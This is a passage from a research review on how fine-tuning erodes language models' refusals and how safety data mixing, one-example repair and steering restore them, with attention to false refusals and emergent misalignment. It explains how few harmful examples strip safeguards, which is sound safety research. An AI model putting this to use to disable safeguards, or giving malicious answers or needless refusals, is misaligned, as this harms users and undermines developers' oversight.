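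A much smaller share of safety examples can also work. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, translation and computer code. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 per run. On average, attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time without safety examples and 4.3% of the time with the best selection of them. Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two points.

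The same share of safety examples can have very different effects on different tasks. Hsiung and colleagues added 3% safety examples to two harmless datasets and used them to fine-tune the Llama 2 model that had learned from the full safety set. On chat summaries, about 480 safety examples cut unsafe responses from 29.7% to 2.7%. On Alpaca, about 1,560 safety examples cut unsafe responses only from 32.3% to 21.7%. Retaining safety behaviour therefore required more safety data for Alpaca, both in number of examples and as a share of the training set.

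### Why the choice of examples can outweigh their number

Adding random examples from a public safety dataset can make a model less safe. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over several tasks, for two such datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, at shares of about 1% and 10%. The two teams used different test requests and judges, so comparisons are most reliable within a row.

| Model and source | Safety share | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis |
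|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | 1% | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues | 10% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | 1% | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Fang and colleagues | 10% | 16.4% | 42.2% | 11.8% |

In every row, BeaverTails left the model far less safe than adding nothing, while Aegis made it safer. Aegis is not reliable everywhere, though, since it raised OLMo 2's rate from about 1% to 2.5%. Both teams attribute the harm from BeaverTails to noisy or low-quality examples. The problem is probably more in its answers than its prompts, because Hsiung and colleagues built their effective safety set from BeaverTails prompts paired with responses from Meta's safe Llama 2 chat model.

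Selection also matters within a good dataset. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the same number of Aegis examples chosen by different rules. The attack success rate was 4.3% with the best rule and 53.7% with the worst. Their preferred method picks prompts for which the model's current response is furthest from the desired refusal. In a simpler test, they paired every harmful prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three model families they tested, training on prompts the model had answered produced safer models than training on prompts it already refused.

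Fang and colleagues found a similar result. They had each model write safety-related requests and answer them, then used a second model to find the unsafe answers. Mixing in this material unedited lowered Llama 3's average attack success rate only slightly, from 6.3% to 5.9%. Deleting the unsafe answers lowered it to 5.0%, and replacing them with safe ones to 0.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from requests the model had answered unsafely, which fits the fact that examples with a low loss change the weights very little. For OLMo 2, which gave fewer unsafe answers, the editing made almost no difference.

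### Similarity to the task and the prompt format

Safety examples seem to work better when they look like the task data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested a method that rewrites safety examples in the format and style of the customer's data. It beat random selection in all six combinations of model and safety dataset. With Aegis, for example, it lowered Qwen's rate from 13.8% to 9.6%. The gains with BeaverTails were larger, but the rewriting may also have corrected some bad answers.

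This need not conflict with Hsiung and colleagues' finding that safety behaviour lasts slightly longer when the original safety data differs from the later task, because the two results concern safety data used at different times. Later training can overwrite what a model learned from the original safety data, whereas safety examples mixed into the later run keep correcting the weights as they change.

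An earlier experiment shows what can happen when safety examples and harmful requests differ in style. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on school mathematics together with 2,483 safety examples. They varied the prompt template, the fixed text around each user's message. Some templates included a safety prompt, a standing instruction to answer safely.

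When training and testing used the same template, the attack success rate on direct harmful requests was between 11% and 46%, depending on the template, and the safety examples cut it to 2.5% or less. The safety examples were less effective against harmful requests written in the style of mathematics problems. The original model answered at most 4% of these requests. After mathematics training the rate was 22% to 41%, and with the safety examples it was 12% to 14%.

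Changing the template helped more. When the team trained without a safety prompt and added one only for testing, the rate was 1% to 4% with the safety examples and 1% to 5% without them. This method needs no safety data, but it reduced accuracy somewhat. In one comparison without safety examples, the model solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems, against 33.5% when both stages used the safety prompt. Switching between two templates that both lacked a safety prompt, however, sometimes made the model less safe. All 100 mathematics-style requests ended with the same harmful request, so the test covers an unfamiliar style but only one kind of harm.

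Safety data can also miss whole subjects. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 1,000 examples of sensible advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models then began giving bad advice about the private data of app users, and the rate of such answers rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. This is a failure of judgement more than a loss of refusals, but the team tried to prevent it in the same way, by mixing in safety data. Adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding 50 examples about privacy brought the rate back to its original level. To choose those 50, however, a developer would have to know in advance which subject the training would affect.

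### The cost in false refusals

A low attack success rate can hide a sharp rise in false refusals. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on computer code, German summaries and science questions in turn. For each task, they mixed 500 safety examples with 5,000 task examples. The safety examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers.

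They compared two ways of using these examples, which they combine in one formula:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta L_{\text{response}} + \alpha L_{\text{match}}$$

$L_{\text{response}}$ trains the model to give the supplied responses, as in ordinary safety data mixing. $L_{\text{match}}$ measures how far the model's scores for each possible next token have moved from the original model's. Training on it is a form of distillation and preserves the original behaviour, including its faults. Setting $\beta$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0 gives the first method, and swapping the two values gives the second.

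With Mistral 7B, ordinary mixing lowered the attack success rate by an average of 51.1 percentage points relative to the original model, but it raised refusals of harmless requests designed to look harmful by 53.4 points. Matching the original model lowered attack success by only 5.4 points and raised these false refusals by 5.1. The pattern was the same with Llama 3 8B. Using both together led to fewer false refusals than ordinary mixing, but Mistral lost some of its gain in safety.

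Scores on the three tasks stayed much the same throughout, so a developer who checked only those scores and the attack success rate would not have noticed the extra refusals. The 150 harmless examples did not prevent them. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of safety data, they also found that safer models generally refused more harmless requests. Measuring how much data it takes to keep safety behaviour, or to restore it, therefore requires a limit on false refusals. Under a strict limit, 500 examples with supplied refusals would fail on Mistral, while the same 500 used for matching might pass.

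### Who can use safety data mixing

Only someone who controls the fine-tuning run can make sure that it includes safety examples. This could be a company adapting an open-weight model for its own product, or a provider of hosted fine-tuning, even though the customer chooses the rest of the data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied hosted fine-tuning, including cases where customers upload harmful examples. They compared several ways of preserving earlier training and found that matching the original model's outputs on stored safety examples gave the best balance of safety and task performance.

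Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data gives a provider less protection when the data is harmful than when it is harmless. When Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned their safest Llama 2 7B model on 100 harmful examples, adding 10 safety examples reduced unsafe responses from 64.0% to 44.3%, still far above the rate before fine-tuning. A provider could add more safety examples or refuse to release the model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train without any safety examples.

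## How little data restores safety behaviour

Ten safety examples have restored safety behaviour in models that lost it after training on 100 harmless examples, and a single example has restored it in a model trained on 1,000 harmful ones. But in another study, hundreds of examples often restored it only partly and made models worse at ordinary tasks. The studies that used the fewest examples did not measure how often the restored models refuse harmless requests, or how easily they lose their safety behaviour again.

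### Safety training, damage and repair in the same models

Guo and colleagues put the same models through extra safety training, damage and repair, so their example counts are easier to compare than counts from separate studies. They trained the official chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each on either 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples that paired harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. All four resulting models had an attack success rate of 0%. Full fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca instructions then broke the safety behaviour of all four.

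| Model and extra safety examples | Attack success after 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before damage | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 256 | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen, 256 | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% |

In both model families, 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples had damaged safety behaviour. The repair made five passes through the safety examples in batches of eight, so it updated the weights only about ten times. Guo and colleagues report that 50 safety examples were enough after 5,000 harmless ones, but they do not give the resulting attack success rates.

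The ratios between these counts depend heavily on which runs one compares.

| Extra safety examples | Harmless examples | Repair examples | Safety training ÷ damage | Damage ÷ repair | Safety training ÷ repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100 | 10 | 2.6 | 10 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 256 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

Restoring safety behaviour took fewer examples than removing it in every row. But the runs with 5,000 harmless examples exaggerate the difference, because 100 had already weakened refusals about as much. The fairer ratio is 10 to 1, although both counts are upper bounds.

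The 10,000 safety examples were also more than the main test required, since 256 produced the same 0%. The additional examples did help on StrongReject, a second set of harmful requests, where the share of requests that did not get a harmful answer rose from 44.8% before the extra training to 90.5% after 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then cut that share to 47.0%. Guo and colleagues give no StrongReject score for a repaired model, so the ten examples may have restored less than the 10,000 had added.

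### Prior safety training and lost ability

All the models in this study started with some safety behaviour. Before the extra training, the official Llama and Qwen models had attack success rates of 6.2% and 7.3%, so the 256 examples only had to remove the remaining few percentage points. Hsiung and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 showed that a base model needs far more examples. The repair probably also benefited from the companies' earlier training, because Guo and colleagues' analysis of the models' internals suggests that much of what the models had learned about harmful requests survived the damage.

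As well as damaging refusals, training on 100 harmless examples lowered the two Llama models' MMLU scores by 14 and 16 points. With a utility limit $u$ of 5 points, the Qwen run with 256 extra examples is the only one of the four that counts as a removal, with a loss of 3.1 points. The other Qwen model lost slightly more than 5 points.

Repair did not restore these abilities. After 5,000 harmless examples and 50 safety examples, the two Llama models scored 33% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. They may refuse harmful requests again, but they are of little use for anything else. On BoolQ, a reading test, repair lowered the scores of the models with 10,000 extra safety examples even further, by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen. Those repairs would exceed a 10-point limit on score loss on BoolQ but not on MMLU, even when the loss is measured from the damaged model's score.

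Low-rank fine-tuning weakened safety behaviour much less with 100 harmless examples than with 5,000. With 100, attack success rose to 24.5% and 11.0% in the two Llama models and to no more than 2.5% in the Qwen models. With 5,000, it rose to 58.8% and 31.2% for Llama and 21.2% and 16.7% for Qwen. Fifty safety examples then restored safety behaviour in these models with hardly any change in MMLU scores. A company that uses low-rank fine-tuning may therefore have little safety behaviour to restore if its dataset is small, and can apparently restore it with little loss of capability if the dataset is large.

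Guo and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no safety examples. They started each response with a stock refusal phrase and let the model continue from there. This cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256. The remedy isn't practical on its own, since answers to harmless questions would also begin with a refusal.

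### Repair with a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, tried to repair damaged models with one safety example. They first fine-tuned three safe models on harmful examples, harmless tasks or a mixture of both. They then trained each damaged model on a single question about getting past security checks, paired with a brief refusal and repeated ten times. The table gives attack success rates before and after this repair. Before any damage, the rates were 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.6% for Mistral 7B and 12.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

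| Data that caused the damage | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 17.0% | 100.0% → 10.6% |
| Harmless chat summaries | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
| Chat summaries and 100 harmful examples | 99.1% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 17.0% | 99.1% → 10.6% |

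All the repaired models ended slightly safer than the originals, and their scores on the summary task changed by at most 0.3 points. The amount of harmful data made almost no difference. In further tests, ten repetitions were enough to repair Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Whether this counts as restoration depends on the ceiling $s$. All twelve repairs in the table succeed if $s$ is the model's own original rate, but only the Llama repairs succeed if $s$ is 5%, because Mistral and Qwen still answered between 10% and 19% of the harmful requests. In the team's tests, adding more safety examples improved safety only slightly, and performance on the original task began to drop noticeably.

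The team also repaired GPT-4.1, a closed model, through OpenAI's hosted service, using ten examples, the minimum the service accepts. The repair cut attack success from 12.4% to 0% in a version fine-tuned on a harmless database task, and from 96.4% to 0% in a version fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. The score on the database task went from 100.0% to 99.8%.

The training itself takes very little compute. On a Llama 2 7B Chat model that had learned the database task, the one-example repair took 0.02 hours on a GPU, a little over a minute, and lowered attack success from 15.4% to 0%. DirectionAlign, which resets some of the altered weights to their original values, took 1.33 hours and left attack success at 2.1%. STAR-DSS also reached 0%, but it added 2.45 hours and has to be part of the fine-tuning run, so it cannot repair a model that someone else has already damaged.

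Earlier repair methods needed more data and achieved less. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) used 2,000 harmful examples to find the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, then set those weights to zero. In its main setting, the share of harmful responses fell only from 79.4% to 64.6%. When Zhang, He and colleagues tested Antidote on their Llama 2 model, it took 0.04 hours and left the attack success rate at 10.8%.

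### The search behind the single example

The one example came from a pool of 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, each paired with a refusal that Llama 2 7B Chat had written. To choose it, the team looked for the example whose effect on the damaged model was closest to an ideal repair. Let $\theta_0$ be the original safe model, $\theta_1$ the damaged one, and $\theta_1^z$ the damaged model after training on example $z$. In simplified form, the procedure picks

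$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{z\in C}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\in H}\,D\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_1^{z}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\in B}\,D\big(\pi_{\theta_1}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_1^{z}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big\}$$

where $C$ is the pool, $H$ is a set of harmful requests and $B$ is a set of ordinary task prompts. $D$ measures how far apart two models' probabilities are for the same prompt. The first term is small when the repaired model treats harmful requests as the original did. The second is small when it still does the new task as the damaged model did.

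The search therefore needs 256 candidates, a copy of the original safe model, and both the harmful requests and the task data from the fine-tuning that caused the damage. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has all of these. Someone who downloads a damaged model from a stranger may have none of them, although the original is easy to get if it was open-weight. The reported repair time of about a minute probably does not include the search.

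But most of the improvement did not depend on the search. The team also repaired a Llama 2 model with a single refusal at a time, one from each of the 11 harm categories. The damaged model had an attack success rate of 95.2%. The repairs lowered it to between 0.6% and 16.4%, with an average of 7.4%, and five of the 11 brought it to 5% or less. Refusals of three requests about harm in general worked better, leaving a rate of 0.3% or less. A carefully chosen refusal lowered the rate to zero.

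The team used the same example on every model in the main experiments, so anyone repairing a similar model could reuse it without repeating the search. They also searched 10,000 examples sampled from each of three public safety datasets. The best single example from each dataset brought Llama 3.1 to 0.0%, Mistral to between 14% and 20%, and Qwen to between 10% and 12%. These figures are close to the main results.

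### False refusals and lost task performance

A single refusal, repeated ten times, could easily teach a model to refuse too much. Zhang, He and colleagues did not test the repaired models on harmless requests that look harmful, which had exposed false refusals in the safety-data experiments. They used MT-bench, which grades written answers to 80 ordinary questions, and the repaired Llama 2 model scored 7.16 out of 10, the same as the original. The repaired model therefore does not refuse everything, but it could refuse every question about "killing" a computer process and still get the same score.

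The team did observe excessive refusal in a related experiment, where they edited the weights directly instead of training them. When they made the edit too strong, the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task score fell rapidly. Guo and colleagues did not test for false refusals either, so neither study shows that its repair meets the definition of restoration when $U$ includes willingness to answer harmless requests.

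There is some evidence that the one-example repair lowers task accuracy more than the original results suggest. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B separately on each of 12 harmless tasks and applied the repair to each resulting model. On one set of harmful requests, the repair reduced the average rate of harmful responses from 22.2% to 2.3% for Llama and from 30.8% to 6.6% for Qwen2. It also lowered average task accuracy from 69.3% to 54.0% for Llama and from 73.0% to 66.6% for Qwen2.

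Llama lost more than 20 points on five of the tasks and at most 5.4 points on the other seven. Its largest loss was on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, where its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. Most ARC questions have four options, so the repaired model did worse than guessing. This suggests that it had stopped answering in the required form, perhaps because it was refusing, but Aliev and colleagues do not explain the drop. They were testing the repair as a rival to their own method, and may have applied it less carefully than its inventors would. Still, the original study covered only three harmless tasks, and three of the five large losses were on general instruction-following datasets unlike any of those tasks.

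Their own method attaches a small network to the fine-tuned model, without changing its weights, to divert harmful prompts to a refusal. On average, harmful responses fell to 0.1% or less on each of three test sets, and task accuracy stayed within a point. A newly fine-tuned model needs only 50 ordinary prompts from its task and no safety examples. But a count of examples per repair leaves out the safety data used in preparation, when the team trained a separate network for each of the fine-tuned models they used as training cases, with about 7,000 harmful prompts each time.

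### Repair with hundreds of examples

*The Art of (Mis)alignment*, the study in which 13 examples removed the safety behaviour of some models, reports much less hopeful results for repair. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared six fine-tuning methods, using each both to damage models and to repair them. Their repair sets were 950 examples from one public safety dataset and 500 from another. To test safety, they asked each model 1,900 unsafe questions and had three other models vote on whether each response was safe.

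The repairs were often only partial. With the 500-example set, most methods lowered the share of unsafe responses by at most 20 percentage points in several of the damaged Llama 3.1 models. The 950-example set worked better. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt, was the most effective method overall, but it also reduced Llama's general abilities the most. Another method, used with the 500-example set, cut one Llama model's average score on four ordinary benchmarks from 77.5 to 55.8, largely because the model no longer followed instructions properly.

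Safety training could also make a model less safe. Most attempts to damage Gemma 2 9B had failed, so some versions were still about as safe as the original when the team tried to repair them. Three of the repair methods raised those versions' rate of unsafe responses. A provider that routinely repairs every model it receives could therefore make some undamaged models less safe.

Thirteen examples removed safety behaviour and 950 only partly restored it, but these figures do not show that repair needs at least 73 times as much data. The team varied the number of harmful examples from 13 to 390 to see how few would work, but they never varied the size of the repair sets. They chose 50 examples from each category of harm so that the repair would cover many subjects. Their main repair experiments also started from models trained on all 390 harmful examples. The study compares methods and does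 not show whether 10 well-chosen examples would have done better than 950.

### Why the studies disagree

The type of damage explains some of the difference, but probably not much. Guo and colleagues repaired accidental damage from harmless data, which should be easier to undo than a deliberate attack. But Zhang, He and colleagues repaired deliberate damage from up to 1,000 harmful examples with no visible difference in the result. The method of damage may matter more than the amount of data. The most effective repair method in Zhang, Li and colleagues' study worked well against four of the six methods of damage they tried.

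How clearly the repair examples refuse seems more important. The two studies with small counts used clear refusals. The larger public datasets were built for preference training, where the preferred response to a harmful prompt only has to be more benign than the rejected one, so it may be a vague or partial answer. A model that imitates such responses learns less about refusing. Zhang, Li and colleagues repaired a model with 390 examples of their own, whose preferred responses were explicit refusals, and these worked better than either public dataset, including the one with 950 examples. However, the comparison favours the 390 examples because they used the same questions as the harmful training data.

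The public datasets do contain examples that can repair a model. Two of the three that Zhang, He and colleagues searched in their further test belong to the same collections as the sets of 500 and 950, and the best single example from each brought Llama 3.1 to 0%. A balanced random sample of hundreds evidently does not have the same effect as one example chosen by a search. This fits the results for safety data mixing, where the choice of examples could also matter more than their number.

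The tests also set very different standards. All three teams tested the official version of Llama 3.1 8B before changing it:

| Study | Test | Unsafe responses from the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, He and colleagues | 330 harmful requests, judged by a specialised classifier | 1.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | The same benchmark, judged by GPT-4o mini | 6.2% |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | 1,900 unsafe questions, judged by majority vote of three models | 35% |

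A repair that returned the model exactly to its original state would score 35% in the last test and look like a failure beside the 0% in the other two. About 13% of the 1,900 questions in that test ask for legal, financial or medical advice, which many people would not expect a model to refuse, but these are too few to explain the whole difference. The judges also disagreed with human raters on about one response in six, which adds uncertainty.

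These results suggest that a few clear refusals can restore a model's refusal of plainly worded harmful requests, which is a narrow but important behaviour. They are weaker evidence about borderline requests and subjects that the repair data do not cover. The 35% score shows how incompletely the original safety training handled such cases, and a repair cannot be expected to do better than the training it restores.

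### Breaking a repaired model again

A repaired model $\theta_2$ might refuse as reliably as the original $\theta_0$ but have a smaller $n_{\text{remove}}(t,u)$, so that less data would be needed to remove its safety behaviour again. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang, He and colleagues tried to break their repaired models a second time.

Guo and colleagues also found that 256 extra safety examples did not make models harder to break. They used two models and two harmless datasets, and in all four comparisons the model with the extra training was less safe than the official one after training on 100 harmless examples. With 10,000 extra examples, the models did better than the official ones in three of the four comparisons, but still ended with rates of about 60% or more. It would be surprising if ten examples made a repaired model harder to break when 256 did not.

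Zhang, Li and colleagues repeatedly removed and restored safety behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. In each of five rounds, they trained the model on 390 harmful examples and then on 950 safety examples. Both kinds of training kept working but gradually lost some of their effect. The rate of unsafe responses after harmful training tended to fall over the rounds, while the rate after safety training tended to rise. The model's general abilities declined modestly.

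The choice of repair data also mattered here. With the 500-example set, the first repair lowered the share of unsafe responses only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds, neither removal nor repair changed the share much, and it settled at about 77%. Repairs worked best with the team's own 390 examples, but the unsafe rates after removal and after repair still gradually moved closer together. Even training on the same questions with the preferred and rejected answers swapped did not return the model to its earlier state. The team merged each round's changes into the weights before starting the next, so traces of earlier rounds may have built up.

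These rounds show that a repaired model can be broken again with the same data, but not whether less data would be enough than the first time. Every round used 390 harmful examples, and 13 might have been enough in the first round, the fifth or both. To find out, a researcher would have to look for the smallest set that breaks the original model, then repeat the search after each repair. The answer matters most to a provider that repairs a model after every customer's fine-tuning. If the model becomes easier to break with each round, the provider would do better to start again from the original, which also avoids the loss of general ability.

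### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause a broader failure called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious responses to prompts unrelated to code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred benign examples restored its normal behaviour.

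Repairing emergent misalignment took a few hundred benign examples, more than the 1 to 50 in the smallest repairs of refusal, but the two kinds of repair are measured differently. Tests for emergent misalignment check for malicious answers to ordinary questions, whereas an attack success rate counts answers to harmful requests. Harmless data can also repair the first behaviour and damage the second. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmless examples were enough to destroy refusals. A model repaired with benign data could therefore stop giving malicious answers and still comply with dangerous requests, so a provider would have to test for both.

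Researchers have also used steering to reverse emergent misalignment without further training. Steering strengthens or weakens particular patterns in a model's internal activity while it responds. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used it to bring four open-weight models' rates of misaligned answers close to the original level. Steering also made models that had been behaving normally give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes restoring good behaviour by reactivating patterns that the harmful fine-tuning had weakened.

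Steering restores safety behaviour without any training examples, but it requires finding the right patterns in the model's internal activity. Vetter and colleagues found them by comparing each model's activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning. The correction also has to stay on, because steering leaves the weights unchanged and the misaligned behaviour returns when the model runs without it. OpenAI's researchers applied it at every token.

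## Why both removal and restoration are cheap

A few examples can remove a language model's safety behaviour, and a few can bring it back. Any explanation of why this behaviour is so fragile has to account for both facts. Researchers have proposed four explanations. One is elasticity, the idea that fine-tuned models tend to slip back towards what they learned in pretraining, in which case removal should take little data but restoration a lot. In the other three, refusal is a kind of switch on top of knowledge that the model keeps, so a little data can turn it off or on.

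### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins, which they call shallow alignment. In their tests, Llama 2 7B Chat began its replies to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A language model chooses each token based on the text so far, so a reply that begins as a refusal usually remains one.

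Suppose that, before safety training, a model begins to comply with harmful requests 70% of the time, and that 90% of the replies that begin this way turn out harmful. The chance of a harmful reply is then

$$P(\text{harmful reply}) = P(\text{compliant opening})\times P(\text{harmful continuation}\mid\text{compliant opening}) = 0.7\times 0.9 = 0.63$$

Safety training that cuts the first factor to 0.01 brings the product below 1% without changing the second factor. If later training raises the first factor back to 0.7, the whole reduction disappears.

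The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B differed from their base versions mainly in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of harmful answers. When the base models were made to begin every reply with a set refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Neither base model had had safety training, so both must have learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

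Fine-tuning seems to act on the same few tokens. When the team trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the probabilities of the first tokens moved most, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six adjustments of the weights. They then tried to protect the openings by giving each token's training signal a weight:

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

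Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token's probability rises above its value in the safe model $\theta_0$. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how quickly it shrinks. The team set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens, so a tenfold rise in probability cuts the weight to 0.02. They set it to 0.1 after the fifth token, where the same rise cuts the weight only to 0.89.

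With these weights, 100 harmful examples raised attack success to only 4.6% in Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma 1.1 7B, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Later tokens could still change almost freely, so this is good evidence that much of the safety behaviour depends on the opening tokens. The protection lowers performance on some tasks. Llama solved 37.4% of school mathematics problems after protected training and 41.7% after ordinary training. Only someone who controls the fine-tuning run can apply the protection.

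Shallow alignment could explain why removing and restoring safety behaviour both take little data, because an attacker has to change only a few probabilities and a repairer only has to change them back. But a base model seems to need much more data to become safe than a damaged chat model does, whereas shallow alignment suggests they should need about the same amount. Hsiung and colleagues' Llama 2 base model needed thousands of safety examples to become about as safe as a damaged Llama 2 chat model became after training on one refusal, though the tests differed. A base model can continue a refusal but has not learned when to start one, and a damaged model may have kept some of that knowledge.

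Depth is also only a partial explanation. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which a reply starts with harmful content and then turns into a refusal. The resulting model lost less of its safety behaviour when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo it.

### A pull back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a model to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer one stretches less. Stiffness corresponds to the amount of training data. Pretraining uses vastly more data than safety training, so later fine-tuning should disturb what the model learned in pretraining far less than what it learned in safety training.

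Their theorem puts this in terms of three datasets: $D_1$ for pretraining, $D_2$ for alignment (the training that includes safety training) and $D_3$ for a small amount of later fine-tuning. Let $k=|D_1|/|D_2|$, which is large, and $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$, which is small. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be scores that the team interpret as how poorly the model fits $D_1$ and $D_2$. Under some assumptions about how the data are distributed,

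$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}>0,\quad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}>0$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". The formula means that each addition to the later data harms the fit to the alignment data about $k$ times as much as it harms the fit to the pretraining data. If a developer used a trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 million for alignment, $k$ is 10,000. If the constant is 1, fine-tuning that worsened the pretraining score by 0.00001 would worsen the alignment score by about 0.1.

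This ratio is large only because the pretraining score hardly changes, not because the alignment score changes much. In the proof, the rate for alignment data shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, and the rate for pretraining data in proportion to $1/k^2$. If $k$ is 10,000, $l$ is 0.01 and the constants are 1, the alignment score changes by a millionth and the pretraining score by a ten-billionth. With ten times as much pretraining data, the ratio rises to 100,000, but the change in the alignment score falls to a ten-millionth.

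The proof gives such small changes because it treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets mixed together. In practice, the model learns the fine-tuning data last, and that data can have a far larger effect than its share of the total would suggest. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmless examples broke a Llama model that had just learned from 10,000 safety examples. In a mixture, those 100 would be about 1% of the fine-tuning data and should barely matter.

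Ji and colleagues also use the sign of $\gamma$ inconsistently. They define each $\gamma$ as a constant minus the compressed length of the data, so it should rise when the model fits the data better, yet they treat a rise as a worse fit. The comparison of sizes still holds, but the claim that both fits get worse doesn't follow from the algebra as written.

### What the elasticity experiments found

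The experimental evidence is more useful than the theorem. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on a dataset split into three equal parts, saved a copy of each model after each part, and had every copy answer a set of new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward training) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (inverse training). If models tend to return to their earlier state, inverse training should be easier, with a lower loss.

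The inverse loss was lower than the forward loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. The table shows the results for safety data, with the inverse loss first.

| Model | Copies 1 and 2 | Copies 2 and 3 | Copies 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2730, 0.2809 | 0.2654, 0.2691 | 0.2845, 0.2883 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2419, 0.2439 | 0.2320, 0.2327 | 0.2464, 0.2606 |
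| Llama 3 8B | 0.2097, 0.2156 | 0.2008, 0.2427 | 0.2277, 0.2709 |

Seven of the nine gaps are smaller than 6% of the forward loss, and the median is under 3%. The other two, both for Llama 3, are about 16% and 17%. On everyday instructions the largest gap was about 30%. These gaps are all far smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that Ji and colleagues derive from their theory. However, the experiment doesn't test that factor directly, because it compares two directions of training, while the theorem compares the damage to two datasets.

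The loss may also be lower because an earlier copy's answers are more predictable than a later copy's, in which case any model would learn them with less loss. The experiment does not include a third model, unrelated to either copy, to test this.

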